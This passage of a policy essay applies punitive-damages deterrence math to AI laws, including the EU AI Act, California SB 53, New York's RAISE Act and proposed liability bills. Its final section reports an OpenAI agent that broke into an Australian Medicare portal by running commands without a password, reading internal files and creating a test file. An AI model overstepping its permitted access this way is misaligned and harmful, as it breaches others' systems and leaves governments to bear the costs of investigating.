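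The Supreme Court had recently made awards like this harder to defend. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer had refused to settle claims against a driver after a fatal crash, risking a judgment far above his policy's limit. The driver and his wife won $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages from the insurer. The Court overturned the punitive award and said that few awards would be constitutional if punitive damages were more than a single-digit multiple of compensatory damages. A ratio of 9 to 1 makes the defendant pay ten times the harm, which is enough under the formula only if the chance of having to pay is at least 10%.

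Utah's highest court had approved the $145 million partly because it thought State Farm would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases. Under the formula, that probability would justify damages of $50 billion for a $1 million loss. The Supreme Court replied that the argument had little to do with the harm to the couple. This is a poor answer to the economic argument, which multiplies the harm because other victims go uncompensated. But the Court had good reason to distrust the 1-in-50,000 estimate. If the true chance had been one in 50, the formula would have given a total of $50 million.

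The jury's award in an earlier case, *BMW v. Gore* (1996), was even closer to the formula. BMW had sold a man a repainted car as new, which reduced its value by about $4,000. It had sold nearly 1,000 such cars across the United States, and the jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages. Alabama's highest court halved the award, but the U.S. Supreme Court found even the reduced amount grossly excessive, partly because Alabama was punishing sales that were legal in other states. The Court accepted that a higher ratio of punitive to compensatory damages may be justified when an injury is hard to detect, so judges can still apply the reasoning in the bedbug case. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), however, the Court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the case.

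These limits are a serious obstacle to Weil's proposed near-miss damages, because his example requires a ratio of 200 to 1. Legislators could write a higher penalty into a statute, which would at least give developers the notice that the Court found missing in *BMW v. Gore*.

### A spill that nobody could hide

Polinsky and Shavell use the *Exxon Valdez* as an example of a case where punitive damages were not justified. The tanker ran aground in Alaska in 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Exxon could not realistically have hidden the spill or its responsibility for it, so p was close to 1 and the right multiplier was about 1. A jury nevertheless awarded $5 billion in punitive damages. An appeals court halved the award, and in 2008 the Supreme Court cut it to $507.5 million, equal to the compensation in the case. The majority accepted that a low chance of detection can justify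 a larger award, but saw no sign of one in this case.

A multiplier of 1 gives the right total only if the company pays for all the harm. After the Exxon Valdez spill, Exxon spent about $2.1 billion on the clean-up and agreed to pay the federal and Alaskan governments at least $900 million more. But a household survey done for the state of Alaska valued the damage to nature at $2.8 billion. If that estimate was right and the clean-up had not already repaired most of the damage, Exxon paid too little for the harm to nature. The remedy would have been to measure that harm properly, since punitive damages based on the jury's anger could have corrected the shortfall only by luck.

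### Fines under the EU's AI Act

Under *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models that intentionally or negligently break the rules. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same cap applies whether the provider ignored its safety obligations, gave the Commission misleading information or refused access to a model. When setting the fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation. It also considers any commitments the provider has made, but the article does not mention the chance of detection.

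The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2, 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that providers of models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

The 3% cap exceeds €15 million once a provider's turnover passes €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). If the chance of having to pay were 50%, the formula would give a fine of that size for about €4.5 billion of harm. A provider with €400 million of turnover would face a maximum of €15 million, which the formula would give for €7.5 million of harm at the same 50% chance.

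The harm an AI model can do depends little on its provider's turnover. A small company could release a very dangerous model, while a company as large as Alphabet makes much of its money from products other than AI models. If a provider has a 50% chance of having to pay, the formula gives a fine of €2 billion for €1 billion of harm, and the cap would allow that fine only if the provider's turnover were at least about €67 billion.

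The chance of a fine may also be well below 50% in the early years. The Commission's AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and can use its formal powers if these fail. Christoph reports that the unit overseeing the riskiest models is small, and that the research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. The Commission opened cases against several large platforms soon after an earlier law, the Digital Services Act, began to apply to them, but none led to a fine in the first year. If the chance were 10%, the €9 billion maximum would be the formula's fine for only €900 million of harm.

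### California and New York

The American state laws have much lower caps. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. It caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

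| Law | Maximum fine | Largest harm matched if p is 50% | Largest harm matched if p is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | $1.5 million | $300,000 |
| EU AI Act, turnover up to €500 million | €15 million | €7.5 million | €1.5 million |
| EU AI Act, company the size of Alphabet | More than €9 billion | More than €4.5 billion | More than €900 million |

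California's definition of catastrophic risk covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. Under the formula, a $1 million fine with a 50% chance of having to pay matches $500,000 of harm. Property damage of $1 billion is about 2,000 times that amount. Fifty deaths would come to about $700 million at the value the US health department uses for a statistical life, or about 1,400 times the $500,000. The AI Act has no equivalent figure in euros because it defines systemic risk by its effects on matters such as public health and safety.

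These laws mostly punish failures to publish, report or follow a plan, which usually add only a little to the chance of a disaster, so comparing a $1 million fine with the full harm of a $1 billion catastrophe is a little misleading. If a late report adds less than 1 in 2,000 to the chance of a $1 billion catastrophe, the expected harm is below $500,000 and a $1 million fine is large enough. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, the same fine is large enough only if the late report adds less than 1 in 2 million.

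The fines look weaker compared with what a developer gains by breaking the law. A reporting duty suits what Cooter called a sanction, which should exceed the gain from disobeying. If the chance of having to pay is 50%, a $1 million fine deters a risk-neutral developer only if staying silent is worth less than $500,000. For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, avoiding a week of bad publicity before a share sale could easily be worth more. Similarly, if a safety framework requires a test that would delay a release by a month and cost the developer $20 million in profit, skipping the test would bring an expected fine of $500,000 and an expected net gain of $19.5 million.

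Regulators have penalties besides fines. In serious cases the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Suppose a provider has a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, €2 billion of it in Europe. Its largest possible fine is €300 million, but a three-month withdrawal would cost it about €500 million in sales. Posner made a similar point about the motel, which could have lost its licence under Chicago's rules and would surely have preferred to pay the punitive damages. Withdrawal can prevent further harm as well as deter, but unlike a fine, it takes a useful product away from customers who have done nothing wrong, so regulators may hesitate to order it except in an emergency.

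Victims can also sue. The EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025, but *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) describes a revised Product Liability Directive that member states must write into national law by December 9, 2026. It lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. Courts can also presume that a product was defective or caused the harm when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. Both changes raise the chance that a company will have to pay.

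Lawsuits make up much of the difference between actual fines and the formula when victims can trace the harm to a developer and the developer can afford the damages. But lawsuits do little to punish a developer that hides a dangerous test result if nobody has been hurt yet, so deterrence in those cases has to come mostly from fines. The $1 million caps are therefore too low for deliberate concealment, even if they are adequate for a late or incomplete form.

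### Bills that would make developers liable

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, wants developers to pay for the harm their AI models cause. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) outlines a bill for legislators to adopt. The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Frontier developers would be strictly liable if their models killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did at least $1 billion of property damage, in one event or over 12 months. The bill would also void contracts that shift a developer's liability to its customers.

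Under the bill, a developer that does $2 billion of damage would owe $2 billion, 2,000 times California's maximum for a single violation. But damages equal to the harm are too low if some responsible developers never have to pay. The bill reduces this problem because victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect, and would have six years to sue after discovering an injury. A developer might still be unable to afford the damages, though if several developers were responsible for the same harm, each would be liable for all of it.

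The thresholds create a sharp jump in what a developer owes. A careful developer whose model causes $990 million of property damage might owe nothing under negligence, while one whose model causes $1.01 billion would owe the full amount. Both sides would have reason to spend heavily arguing over the last few million dollars of damage. The bill also leaves near misses to existing law, which is the opposite of Weil's approach. A legislature could combine the two approaches by imposing strict liability at every level of harm, with extra damages for accidents that reveal a larger danger.

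The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, may reach more of those smaller accidents. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the bill would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would help people who never chose to use an AI system and have no contract with its developer. But if damages were limited to the loss in each case, a developer would still pay too little when most victims never found out what had happened.

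### The Medicare portal

The case of the OpenAI agent that entered an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026 shows what these rules do and do not cover. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password, read parts of the internal program files and settings, and created a small test file.

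The known harm was small. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had opened public and non-public files but was not believed to have reached personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He later described the direct implications as minor. The government still had to investigate, with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber intelligence agency. For *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, Stone (2026) asked officials how much staff time the investigation had taken and what other work it had delayed, but nobody could tell him. Those costs belong in h because taxpayers, not OpenAI, bore them.

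OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach and another 30 to report it. It found the breach while reviewing billions of its agents' past runs, and reported it to Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, by emailing the agency's public inbox for security tips. Staff there first saw the email about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

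If OpenAI had been legally required to report the breach within 72 hours of discovery, the government would have known 27 days sooner, but the deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery. California's law would probably not have applied even if the breach had happened there, because its definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers deaths, injuries and models that deceive their own developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely.

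Australian prosecutors had few legal options. The most relevant offence is unauthorised access to restricted data. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie explained that an AI agent cannot legally hold intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove the company's intent or knowledge, which would be very difficult if the agent acted in a way nobody had directed or foreseen. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the law firm Sparke Helmore, also identifies intention as a likely obstacle in such cases.

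Even a conviction would have cost OpenAI little. The maximum sentence for the offence is two years in prison, which Australia's general sentencing rules convert into a maximum fine of about A$198,000 for a company. If the chance of having to pay is 50%, the formula sets that fine for A$99,000 of harm. Twenty specialists at A$1,000 a day each would cost more than that in a week and a half. Australia's privacy law allows penalties of A$50 million or more, but only for serious interference with people's privacy, and investigators had found no sign of that.

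If the response cost the government A$1 million and one in ten such intrusions is detected, the formula gives a fine of A$10 million. A company that reported an intrusion as soon as it happened should pay only about A$1 million, because the probability of detection would then be close to 1. The A$9 million difference would give a company that found an intrusion good reason to report it quickly, and even the A$1 million fine would be five times the current maximum.

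Albanese said in September that an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). In November, he did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the company had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. The government instead announced plans for an AI regulator and compulsory reporting of breaches, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that broke safety rules, refused independent checks of their models or failed to report incidents quickly.

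The government also accepted a recommendation to consider a new "failure to prevent" offence. A company would be guilty if its model did something harmful that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would no longer have to prove that anyone intended the harm. They would have to show what steps were reasonable, as in a negligence case, but that might not have been hard here. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that OpenAI could have prevented the hack by disconnecting the agent's computer from the internet.

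An offence that depends on harm would still lead to small fines if courts considered only the harm that investigators found, even though the next agent might reach patient records. If running an agent with reduced safeguards adds 1 in 1,000 to the chance of a breach that does A$1 billion of harm, the expected harm is A$1 million. A regulator that catches one in ten companies doing this should fine each company it catches A$10 million, whether or not the agent breaks into anything.
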